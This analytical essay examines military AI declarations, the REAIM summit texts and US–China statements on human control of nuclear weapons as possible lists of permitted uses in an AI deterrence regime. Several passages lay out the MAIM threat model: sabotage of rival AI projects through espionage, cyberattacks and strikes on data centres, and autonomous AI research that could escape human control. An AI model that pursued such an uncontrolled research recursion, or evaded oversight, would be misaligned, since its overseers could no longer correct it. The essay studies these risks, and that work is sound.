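# Military AI Declarations and US–China Statements on Nuclear Control as Lists of Permitted Uses

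## What a list of permitted military AI uses would do in a deterrence regime

Since 2023, governments have issued several texts on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI), none of them legally binding. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and invited other states to endorse it. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, 2024 and 2026 each produced an outcome document. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader, spoken understanding about the role of humans in military decisions.

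Together, the texts roughly sort military AI uses into a very few that governments reject, many that they accept with precautions, and the rest, which no text mentions. The precautions mostly concern accidents, unlawful attacks and machines that behave unexpectedly. Some strategists now want rival powers to threaten to wreck each other's most dangerous AI projects. States that make such threats need a way to tell those projects from ordinary military activity, and a list sorted this way would also serve that purpose.

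### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out the best-known deterrence scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Under MAIM, a state that seeks sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly every cognitive task, should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt before it succeeds.

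In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the scheme, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that rivals would go so far because a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could out-invent everyone else in weaponry and might even undo nuclear deterrence. Assurances of peaceful intent would not comfort rivals, and they give the example of American assurances to Russia. Rivals would also have ways to disrupt the leader. The data centres behind the leading models cost billions and give off so much heat that their owners cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Any state that can cause such disruption can therefore threaten it. The United States and China are the obvious pair, but a country with a weak AI programme may have more to fear, and Hendrycks and Khoja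 think it might turn to outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader.

The steps escalate from espionage, which a state needs to learn what its rival is building, to covert cyberattacks and then physical strikes on data centres. Each step signals rising alarm and gives the other side a chance to stop or negotiate before the next. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss these steps in advance, to avoid fortifying their data centres in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, and eventually to let one another verify what happens inside them.

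Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction but works differently. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, so the victim must survive and know who attacked. Under MAIM, the saboteur moves first, and the prospect of sabotage can deter even if nobody learns who carried it out.

Hendrycks and Khoja name an "intelligence recursion" as the trigger, which *Superintelligence Strategy* defines as fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to the present kind, in which AI only assists people. In such a recursion, a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state might engineer the next generation of AI without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja single this out because it could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close, and because with so little human oversight the state that started it might lose control of the result,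 which would alarm even its allies. They count on a recursion taking months or years to yield superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and interfere, but one of their critics expects days or weeks. Critics also doubt that the threat of interference would stop a determined state. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is friendly to deterrence but warns that it carries a risk of military escalation.

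A recursion happens in a research programme, perhaps a private company's, and need not involve the military. It is the clearest case of a destabilizing project, meaning an AI project that a rival would regard as grounds for a deterrent response. A government might consider other projects destabilizing too, and military ones are natural candidates.

### Why the threat needs a line

As Myerson (2018) points out in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, a deterrent threat has to come with a promise to respond better to better behaviour, because people who expect punishment whatever they do have no reason to change what they do.

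Suppose a destabilizing project is worth G more to a state than the tolerated work it could do instead, and the state would lose C if rivals sabotaged either one. Rivals sabotage destabilizing projects with probability p and tolerated ones with probability q. The state gives up the destabilizing project only if (p − q) × C is larger than G. If C is 100, G is 30, p is 80% and q is 10%, the product is 70 and the state gives up the project. If rivals then have trouble telling the two kinds of project apart and q rises to 60%, the product falls to 20 and the state goes ahead, even though the threat against the destabilizing project is as strong as before.

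A list of permitted uses would affect q. It supplies the promise half of the bargain by stating that a rival may, for example, automate its supply depots without losing a data centre for it. Red lines, the stated limits whose crossing is meant to bring a response, affect p. A regime with red lines but no list of permitted uses leaves every large computing project under suspicion, especially where intelligence is poor, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its owner runs in it.

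Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a deterrence threshold can be somewhat vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and rivals seem reluctant to test the limit. Courts likewise enforce standards such as "reasonable" that no statute spells out. Hendrycks and Khoja concede, however, that a threshold as ill-defined as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would not shape anyone's expectations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, instead states explicitly that countries may take "Protective Actions" against a country developing superintelligence, on the grounds that clear incentives deter better and that a written description of acceptable action makes abuse harder.

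Vagueness seems much easier to justify for the red line than for the protected zone. Ambiguity works in the nuclear example partly because everyone knows that many hostile acts in cyberspace, including ordinary spying, will certainly not bring a nuclear response. Without that knowledge, people would avoid harmless conduct out of fear, or conclude that they gain nothing by restraint.

Making a red line more precise can also create problems, at least when the line restricts research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which participants disagreed about whether red lines on autonomous AI research would work at all. One observed that the more concrete such a line becomes, the less it has to do with the abstract danger that prompted it. Another, at a leading AI company, thought that getting people to verify their compliance would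 be "a nightmare". These interviews only record opinions, but they are the opinions of people whose work an inspector would have to classify. A military use such as launching a nuclear weapon is far easier to name, which makes the existing texts somewhat appealing as a starting point.

### What counts as military AI

A list of permitted military AI uses would have to sort very different applications. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares AI to the computer or the internal combustion engine, as a general-purpose technology with many applications, any of which could help or harm stability. Nobody would try to ban such a general technology from armies, but states might try to rule out particular uses of it.

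Military uses of AI range from routine administration to nuclear command. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), an article from the US Defense Department's news service, counts finance, payroll, accounting, recruiting and promotion as military AI along with weapons. Logistics is another routine use. Intelligence analysis software collects and combines data from surveillance and reconnaissance. A decision-support system also analyses, predicts or recommends, while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state receives warning of a nuclear attack and decides on and orders nuclear use. AI could be used at many points in NC3, most of them well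 short of the launch order.

The dangers differ from one use to the next. A payroll error is a nuisance. Errors in decision support can be harder to notice, since a commander under time pressure may come to approve whatever the machine proposes, and CNAS notes that the race for speed usually associated with autonomous weapons could also arise among decision aids. With autonomous weapons, the problem is judgement. A human officer can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but CNAS held in 2021 that the most advanced AI of the day could not. Today's language models handle broad instructions far better, though it does not follow that a drone in a contested strait would. Nuclear early warning lacks training data, because machine learning relies on large numbers of examples and there have been too few nuclear attacks to provide them.

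These are mostly risks of inadvertent war. MAIM addresses deliberate attempts at dominance and loss of control over superintelligence, so a use that is alarming for one set of risks can be irrelevant to the other.

Actual programmes also cut across categories. The American military AI strategy of January 2026 has seven lead projects, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. One develops tactics for fighting with and against drone swarms. Another, Agent Network, builds AI agents for everything from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, so it spans both decision support and weapons. A third aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years. Others put AI agents into office work and logistics, or give all personnel access to commercial models such as Gemini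 and Grok. The strategy also requires that the newest commercial models reach the forces within 30 days of public release. The same model could thus draft a supply officer's memo and help plan a campaign, so a list of permitted uses would have to distinguish between uses of the same software.

### Treaties, declarations, summit texts and readouts

A treaty binds the states that join it. In American usage, the word covers only agreements that go to the Senate, but presidents also conclude executive agreements that bind the country under international law. Under the federal rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations, the parties to either kind of agreement must intend to bind themselves legally and not merely politically. The rule gives the Final Act of the Helsinki Conference, the East–West accord of 1975, as an example of a text that does not meet this requirement.

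A political declaration is a public statement of intent by states that creates no legal obligation. Each government endorses it individually and can abandon it without breaking the law. Non-binding instruments can still carry "significant moral and political incentives for compliance", as the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* puts it. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, the State Department has had to report the more significant ones, including a multilateral "Political Understanding" on responsible military AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), a briefing for Congress. The requirement does not cover instruments that the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies conclude under their own authority, which may well include a good deal of military AI cooperation.

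A summit outcome document has the same legal standing, but a government can take part in the summit and debate the draft without endorsing the result.

Leaders who meet in person can also commit themselves, or appear to, through joint statements and announcements. WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* reported that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement after their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, affirming that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The statement, whose wording all three leaders agreed on, commits their governments politically. Trump also announced that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details, and the announcement commits at most Trump himself.

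A readout is one government's written summary of a meeting, and the other side need not have agreed to it. A purely spoken account ranks below a readout. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the Trump–Xi understanding on humans in military decisions appeared in no written statement after the talks; US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for advanced AI.) The two governments described the meeting differently. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent's version, in which SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that of the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which has Xi calling for AI to remain "under human control" and, in the passage Rediff quotes, does not mention military action. American law may not require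 the understanding to be put in writing. The State Department must write down the substance of oral binding agreements, but the Congressional Research Service finds no equally explicit rule for oral non-binding ones.

### Five questions for each document

Any of these texts might help a deterrence regime, in which states hold back from certain AI projects because rivals threaten to disrupt them. To find out whether one does, a reader can ask:

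1. Which uses do the governments rule out by name?
2. Which uses do they accept, and on what conditions?
3. Which uses and projects do they leave unmentioned?
4. Which governments accept the text, and in what form?
5. Could anyone check whether they comply?

The fourth matters because a promise of toleration is useful only from states that might otherwise carry out the sabotage. The fifth is difficult for software because satellites cannot photograph it. Without inspections, states can still use confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or a notification, that reduce misunderstanding between rivals. Some of the texts may be more useful as such measures than as rules.

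A named limit is a use that the governments say should not happen. A conditional permission is a use that they accept if stated safeguards are met. Silence means that a text does not mention a use or project, so readers have to infer its status.

*Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2024) reports two sentences on AI from the White House readout of the Biden–Xi meeting in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. In the first, the leaders affirm "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This implies a named limit, that a machine should not make that decision. In the second, they stress the need to weigh the risks and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". This is a very generous conditional permission, since it allows development without setting a test of prudence.

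The two sentences the leaders affirmed in Lima contain nothing specific about software that warns of incoming missiles, programs that recommend targets to a general, autonomous weapons with conventional warheads, or the fully autonomous AI research that MAIM is most meant to deter. Whether this omission amounts to permission is a separate legal question. The more immediate problem for a deterrence regime is that the two governments may interpret it differently. One may decide that it is free to automate its early-warning system, while its rival may regard the same system as a step towards a first strike. Nothing in the Lima statement would help either government determine which had misread the other.

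## The US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI

The US State Department published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, twenty-one months before Biden and Xi met in Lima. It is far longer than the statement from that meeting. The original version had twelve clauses, including one on nuclear weapons. The version that other governments endorsed in November 2023 has ten measures and omits nuclear weapons. Both versions accept every kind of conventional military AI, subject to conditions.

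### The launch in The Hague

Bonnie Jenkins, then Under Secretary of State for Arms Control, launched the declaration at the first REAIM summit in The Hague on 16 February 2023. She invited all states to "join us in implementing international norms", according to Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023). TribLive reported that she hoped the declaration would become a focal point for cooperation between governments.

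Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then on loan to the Pentagon, wrote the declaration, according to Penn Global's *Rules of Engagement*, a profile from his university. The Pentagon had adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020 (responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability), and three weeks before the summit it had updated Directive 3000.09, its internal rule on autonomous weapons. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, treats the declaration as an attempt to spread these rules, and similar ones from NATO, to other countries.

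The choice of a non-binding text was contentious. Governments had been discussing lethal autonomous weapons for years in a UN group of experts, which can act only by consensus. A clear majority wanted a binding instrument, but the United States opposed one. In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the law of war. Campaigners for such a treaty saw a list of good practices as a diversion. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The United States told the UN in 2024 that the declaration was "complementary to but independent from" the expert group's talks.

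The campaigners had asked for a category of weapon that states agree not to build. They were worried about civilians, not deterrence, but a deterrence regime could also use such a category. The American approach avoids these categories. Jenkins described it as "responsible speed", meaning that armed forces should adopt AI quickly and carefully.

For more than eight months, no other government publicly endorsed the text.

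### From twelve clauses to ten

On 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of states to endorse the declaration, whose wording had changed since February. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, dates the new version to 9 November. The table compares the measures in the November *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* with the February clauses, as reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The table uses the November text's lettering.

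| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | States adopt, publish and implement principles for their armed forces | Armed forces adopt and implement "these principles" (A); publicity moves to the closing commitments |
| Law | "Effective" steps, such as legal reviews, so that forces use AI "only" in lawful ways | "Appropriate" steps, without "only"; a new sentence on using AI to protect civilians (B) |
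| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement in nuclear decisions | No mention |
| Senior oversight | Covers "all" high-consequence applications | "All" disappears; oversight should be effective and appropriate (C) |
| Bias | "Deliberate" steps against unintended bias | "Proactive" steps (D) |
| Care | Appropriate care, including "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Appropriate care (E) |
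| Audit | Auditable methods, data and documentation | The same, but transparent to and auditable by "relevant defense personnel" (F) |
| Training | Users understand what a system can and cannot do | The same, and training should reduce automation bias (G) |
| Purpose | Explicit, well-defined uses | Unchanged (H) |
| Testing | Rigorous testing throughout a system's life; monitoring of systems that keep learning | Nearly unchanged; monitoring becomes one example of a method (I) |
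| Shut-off | Designers build in the ability to detect unintended consequences and to deactivate a system | These abilities become examples of "appropriate safeguards" (J) |
| Further talks | Talks continue and take in exports of military AI | Talks move to the closing commitments; no mention of exports |

The declaration went from twelve clauses to ten because the revision dropped the nuclear clause and moved the clause on further talks out of the list to the end of the text. Michael Depp, a researcher at CNAS, considered all the other changes either improvements or very minor. In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), he particularly welcomed the mention of automation bias, the human tendency to trust a machine too much.

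Some of the changes look less harmless. The February text called for states to design their military AI so that people could switch it off, but the November text lists the off switch as one safeguard that a state might consider appropriate. The November text also drops the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which came from Directive 3000.09. The phrase was vague, but it was the only place where the text connected the care that people should take with a person's own judgment about an action. Measure G still mentions "context-informed judgments", but as a purpose of training.

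The removal of the export sentence is also a loss. The closing commitments still include the promise of further discussion, which Depp wrote had been abandoned, but the reference to exports is gone. A government whose own forces follow every measure can therefore sell the same system to a buyer who follows none of them, without having to discuss the sale with the other endorsers.

The definition of AI also changed slightly. The February examples of what AI does ended with "taking action", according to DefenseScoop, while the November list ends with "generating recommendations". The definition still covers software that acts, including AI that guides an autonomous machine, but the new wording makes clear that the measures also apply to programs that only advise.

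### The missing nuclear clause

The February clause called for human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment in a joint paper for a 2022 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the clause invited other states to do the same. The scope of "informing and executing" is debatable, but this was the only one of the declaration's twelve clauses that identified a task machines should not take over.

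Depp attributes the deletion to many signatories' reluctance to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them, but he cites no official or document for this. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) comment on the November text paragraph by paragraph but never mention the deleted nuclear clause. Shawn Steene was a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons who helped develop the declaration, so he was well placed to explain the deletion.

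Depp's explanation is plausible. A government that thinks nobody should have nuclear weapons may well dislike signing a sentence on how to decide properly about using them. But the reluctance evidently had limits, because more than 60 states, most of which must have had no nuclear weapons, accepted nearly the same clause in the outcome document of the 2024 REAIM summit.

The deletion did not change American policy. In spring 2024 Paul Dean, of the State Department's arms control bureau, said the United States "would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI". According to Nordot, he cited the public statement with Britain and France and said Washington would welcome a similar one from China and Russia. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records that the Trump administration repeated the commitment in May 2026.

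The clause would probably have added little among states that have endorsed the declaration, because Britain, France and the United States had already made the promise elsewhere. It might have been new only for Israel, which has never officially acknowledged its nuclear weapons. Depp recommended pursuing the clause among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include China and Russia.

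### What the ten measures require

Steene and his co-author Chris Jenks, a US Army adviser on the law of war who did not work on the declaration, say that "military AI capabilities" covers everything from payroll to weapons and is not a euphemism for armed robots. They quote a US fact sheet stating that the norms apply "regardless of a system's functionality or scope of potential effects". The State Department therefore chose not to sort systems by type.

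A rule this broad, which has to fit both a payroll program and a missile, cannot be very specific about either. Eight of the ten measures rely on words that are open to interpretation, such as "appropriate", "relevant" or "minimize".

Under measure A, armed forces should adopt the principles. Under measure B, states should take steps to keep their use of AI within international law, in particular international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war and, for example, forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. A legal review is one such step. Steene and Jenks would also count training in the law of armed conflict or a procedure for reporting violations. States already had to obey the law, so measure B adds a procedure but no new prohibition. It also encourages states to consider how AI could protect civilians better than the law requires.

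Under measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems with "high-consequence applications". The text does not define this phrase and gives weapons as the only example. Steene and Jenks point out that the measure does not cover use, so a senior official might approve a system before it reaches the troops but would not need to approve each strike. They take Directive 3000.09 as their model, under which senior officials review most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the weapons enter service.

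Measure C comes closest to dividing military AI into classes because it singles out high-consequence systems, which a deterrence regime would also have reason to identify. But each endorsing state decides for itself which systems count as high-consequence and need not disclose its decision. Systems that do count get more attention from senior officials, who may then approve them.

Under Measures E and G, the people who build and operate the systems should take appropriate care, and anyone who uses a system or approves its use should have enough training to know its limits. The training is meant to counter automation bias, and Steene and Jenks think that understanding a system will reduce it. Training probably helps, but a well-trained officer who has to review two hundred recommendations in a morning may still approve them without much thought, and the measure on training does not address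 workload.

The remaining measures are about engineering. Measure D covers only unintended bias, because an army may deliberately favour, for example, air defence specialists when it selects people for promotion. Measure F newly requires methods and data to be transparent as well as auditable, which Depp saw as a stronger form of accountability. But Steene and Jenks explain that only a state's own defence personnel need to understand and audit them. The measure therefore gives rival governments no access to these methods or data.

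Measures H and I belong together because engineers can design for an explicit, well-defined use and testers can check whether they succeeded. Steene and Jenks warn that a system with a vague purpose is more likely to do things nobody intended. Testing should be more rigorous where failure would be more serious, and systems that keep learning in service need extra checks that their safety features have not degraded.

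Measure H is easy to apply to a missile seeker or a payroll program, but harder to apply to a general-purpose language model that serves a whole headquarters. A conscientious army could define and test each task as a separate use, but a less conscientious one could define the use as "staff support" and claim to have complied.

Measure J calls for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system. Steene and Jenks give the example of a space rocket whose automatic monitoring can destroy it in flight faster than a human controller could. Automatic control is safer in this case, which explains why the drafters did not simply require a person to control deactivation.

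Hitoshi Nasu, who teaches law at the US Military Academy, examined this measure in the Lieber Institute's *Nova 2, Legion-X, and the AI Political Declaration* (2023), using two drone systems available to Israel as examples. Nova 2 is a small drone that maps buildings and tunnels without a pilot or a satellite signal. Legion-X controls groups of drones that can carry grenade-sized explosive charges. Nasu finds fault with all the obvious triggers for shutting a drone down. A time limit may expire too early, or long after the drone has begun to malfunction. A drone that shuts down whenever it loses contact with its operator gives up one of the main advantages of autonomy. The declaration's own trigger, "unintended behavior", is hard to define in terms that an engineer can measure. If a Legion-X drone becomes slightly worse at telling soldiers from civilians, that may be reason enough to stop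 it, but a Nova 2 that starts bumping into walls can keep operating.

Nasu also argues that measure J might become law. In the *Nuclear Tests* case, the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by public statements to stop testing in the atmosphere. Governments that publicly promise safeguards beyond what existing law requires might bind themselves in the same way. If enough governments consistently build such safeguards and come to regard them as obligatory, a rule of customary law might also emerge, and it would apply even to China and Russia unless they objected. Nasu concedes that the measures use "should", which normally signals no obligation, and Steene and Jenks state explicitly that the declaration adds none. The comparison with France seems rather strained, because a promise of "appropriate safeguards" lacks the clarity and specificity of the French statements.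 A customary rule would need years of consistent practice.

Nasu also observes that safeguards of this kind assume armies will use AI where human control is limited or absent. He welcomes this assumption because he considers "human control" a hollow notion that has stalled the debate on autonomous weapons. On his reading, measure J provides for autonomous weapons and sets a condition for using them.

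### A targeting tool under the ten measures

Suppose an army wants a decision-support system that combines drone video with intercepted radio traffic and produces a daily list of buildings that probably hold ammunition. An officer accepts or rejects each entry, and aircraft strike the accepted buildings.

The army first has to define the use (H). "Finding ammunition stores in rural areas" is specific enough, but "supporting operations" is too vague if officials take the measure seriously. Testers then run the software on areas where the army already knows the answers and measure how often it is wrong (I). They also check for unintended bias (D), such as a tendency to mark the warehouses of one ethnic group because most of the training examples came from its villages. The developers keep records of their data and methods for the army's own auditors (F). Lawyers check whether forces can use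 the lists lawfully (B), and senior officials should oversee the software because it helps to decide what the army bombs (C). The officers take a course on the software's errors (G) and exercise appropriate care (E), and someone must be able to notice errors in the lists and shut the software down (J). The army must have adopted the principles (A) for all of this to happen routinely.

An army that does all this has a better tool than one that does not, but the ten measures set no maximum error rate, no minimum time for review and no limit on the number of targets. Suppose the list has 100 entries and 10 of them are wrong. If officers spend half an hour on each entry, they might catch 8 of the errors, but the review takes 50 hours of work a day. If they spend one minute on each, they finish in under two hours but might catch only 2, and the aircraft then bomb 8 buildings by mistake. These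 figures are invented, but any army with such a tool faces this choice. An official who preferred the quick method could say that trained officers were exercising judgement, and measure G contains no figure that would contradict him.

Suppose the army now removes the officer and lets the software send coordinates directly to an armed drone. The weapon no longer has a human "in the loop", which in the Pentagon's 2012 terminology means an operator who must select and authorise specific targets, so the decision aid has become part of an autonomous weapon system. The army would have to define the new use, test the system again and present it to lawyers and senior officials, who might well demand a better way to shut it off. If they were satisfied, the weapon would comply with the declaration. The preamble requires a "responsible human chain of command and control" during operations, but a commander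 who orders the drones into action and answers for the results can claim to provide one. The February version's reference to "appropriate" levels of human judgement would have given an objector slightly stronger grounds, though those levels could presumably be low for some weapons.

The American government does not regard this outcome as a loophole. Its 2025 submission to the UN, *Resolution 79/239 “Artificial Intelligence in the military domain”*, lists automating "target identification, tracking, selection, and engagement" among the possible humanitarian benefits of AI, on the grounds that greater precision saves civilian lives.

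A foreign intelligence service would struggle to tell a careful army from a careless one, because both use the same drones and servers, and the test results and audit records that would distinguish them stay inside the defence ministry. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about how they implement the declaration's measures, but each state decides what is appropriate, and the declaration includes no provision for inspection.

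### Who endorsed it

Counts of the endorsing states differ slightly. Steene and Jenks count 32 at the time of Harris's announcement on 1 November 2023, while Depp counts 31 original signatories, perhaps because he leaves out the United States. On 13 November, the U.S. State Department (2023) announced that 45 other governments had endorsed the declaration, from large allies such as Britain and Japan to Malawi and San Marino. Vergun reported a total of 47 the following week.

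The number of endorsing states reached 54 by March 2024, when the State Department held the first plenary meeting. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports 161 participants from 60 countries, so several governments evidently attended without having endorsed the text. The endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. By late November 2024 the State Department's website listed 58 endorsing states, and the American submission to the UN gave the same figure for March 2025.

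China has not endorsed the declaration, though some press coverage suggests that it has. IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*, for example, describes the American declaration and then reports that the United States and China signed "the declaration" along with more than 60 nations. In The Hague, China supported the summit's own document, a separate "call to action". Wang, in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, described China as "notably absent" from the American text in November 2023, and Penn Global lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as outside it a year later.

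Analysts told Wang that China preferred multilateral discussion to limits on its military options. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the November text barely limits those options. American sponsorship may have put China off as much as the content did.

Some friendlier states had not endorsed the declaration either. In March 2024 Depp noted the absence of Norway, a NATO member, and the Philippines, where the United States hopes to base autonomous systems. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, were also missing, as was Israel, which joined later that year. In a 2025 submission to the UN, Israel listed some of the practical measures it considers basic and widely shared. The list includes legal reviews, senior oversight and appropriate care, but omits testing, well-defined uses and deactivation. Israel did not reject the omitted measures, and had accepted them by endorsing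 the declaration, but its selection suggests that endorsers do not give all ten measures equal weight. Ukraine, like Israel, endorsed the declaration while at war, so the declaration does not seem to deter governments that depend heavily on military technology.

Depp remarks that a text accepted only by like-minded states mostly records what they already do. It can still help allies work together, and smaller armed forces may learn from larger ones how to test software. But China has not endorsed the declaration, so it does little to support a deterrence regime between the United States and China. If the declaration implied any promise to tolerate well-managed military AI, the 58 endorsing governments would have made that promise mostly to friendly states.

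### American policy since January 2025

The Trump administration did not immediately drop the declaration. In its 2025 submission to the UN, it praised the ten measures and called the American approach to military AI the "gold standard". In the same document, it rejected any new legal prohibition and dismissed "meaningful human control", the phrase many campaigners want in a treaty, as a political slogan.

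In the submission, the United States also argued that under the law of war, a weapon needs no authorisation and is lawful unless a rule prohibits it. It added that nobody should presume a restriction just because the technology is new. The submission cites decades of practice, from the computers that aimed naval guns in the Second World War to the Patriot air-defence system and missiles that lock on to a target after launch. On this view, any military use of AI that the declaration does not mention is permitted unless existing law forbids it. This is a conventional legal argument, but it does not show that a rival will tolerate every lawful use. A state deciding whether to sabotage a project will consider what the project could do to it and may not care whether the project is legal.

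By early 2026 the declaration's meetings and working groups had stopped. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* dates the halt to the change of administration in 2025. The United States could let the declaration lapse simply by no longer convening the other endorsers. In October 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on responsible military AI that it had previously supported, and in February 2026 it and China both declined to join the third REAIM summit's declaration, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

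The ten measures were modelled on American rules, so the Pentagon could keep applying their content even if the diplomacy ended. The most important of these rules is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and calls the first military policy on autonomous weapons anywhere. It is much narrower than the declaration, since it leaves out payroll, logistics and most decision support, but it is also far more specific. A developer of an autonomous weapon needs approval from senior reviewers at two fixed points, and the rules aim to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things the operators did not mean to hit. The directive regulates autonomous weapons without banning them. Because it is an internal military order, the US government can change it or grant exceptions without consulting anyone abroad.

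According to Just Security, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and limits the constraints on AI to the formula "any lawful use". That formula keeps the legal core of the declaration's measure B and leaves the other nine measures to whatever internal rules remain in force. The strategy also requires new commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of release, which is hard to reconcile with measures H and I, because 30 days may be enough to test a model for a few clearly defined tasks but hardly for everything that three million people might do with it.

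The phrase "any lawful use" was also at issue in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful uses are off limits. Anthropic's two exclusions are the kind of named limit that the declaration lacks. But a rival government could not rely on them even if the company won the dispute, because they apply only to Anthropic's products and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor.

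The United States announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. Making the command permanent suggests that the United States expects autonomous weapons to become an ordinary part of its forces. China may well find that alarming, but it could not say that this breaks the declaration, because the ten measures allow any number of autonomous weapons once they have been tested and reviewed by lawyers and senior officials.

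## The three summits on responsible military AI

Bonnie Jenkins launched the Political Declaration at the first summit, which also produced its own text, the REAIM Call to Action. China signed the Call to Action. South Korea hosted a second summit in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain hosted a third in A Coruña in February 2026. Of the two later texts, China signed neither, and the United States signed only the one from Seoul. The Seoul signatories named two uses of AI that should not happen, but the A Coruña text includes neither limit.

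### The Call to Action (The Hague, February 2023)

Some 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups came to The Hague for the summit, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). The document has 25 points, and seven of the first sixteen begin with "We recognise". Its signatories do not rule out any use of AI.

The signatories accept military AI on very general conditions. Armed forces should use it "in full accordance with international legal obligations" and without undermining security, stability or accountability. In point 6 they promise to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". This does not require humans to make the decisions, because a person can be accountable for a decision without making it. For example, a colonel who switches on a system that picks its own targets can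 be court-martialled for the results.

Point 12 calls for safeguards and human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". The phrase could support opposite policies. One army might conclude that its officers should have fewer recommendations to check, and another that officers are too slow to check them at all. In point 8 the signatories warn that adopting AI prematurely may cause inadvertent harm, but also that failing to adopt it in time "may result in a military disadvantage". The second warning is odd in a text about restraint, and a government accused of rushing could quote it in its own defence.

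The Call to Action contains nothing on nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons or weapons proliferation. Its only reference to decision support is the observation that AI can "shape and impact decision making". Sterling (2023) reported in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* that human rights experts and academics complained that the statement ignored AI-guided drones, "slaughterbots" that kill without human intervention, and the risk that AI could escalate a conflict. The complaint about escalation was a little unfair, since the preamble lists it among worldwide concerns, but the signatories propose nothing specific to reduce it.

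Most of the remaining points are invitations to do things such as write a national strategy, train soldiers or share good practice. The Dutch government also announced a Global Commission to work out how to define military AI and under what conditions states could govern it.

### The Blueprint for Action (Seoul, September 2024)

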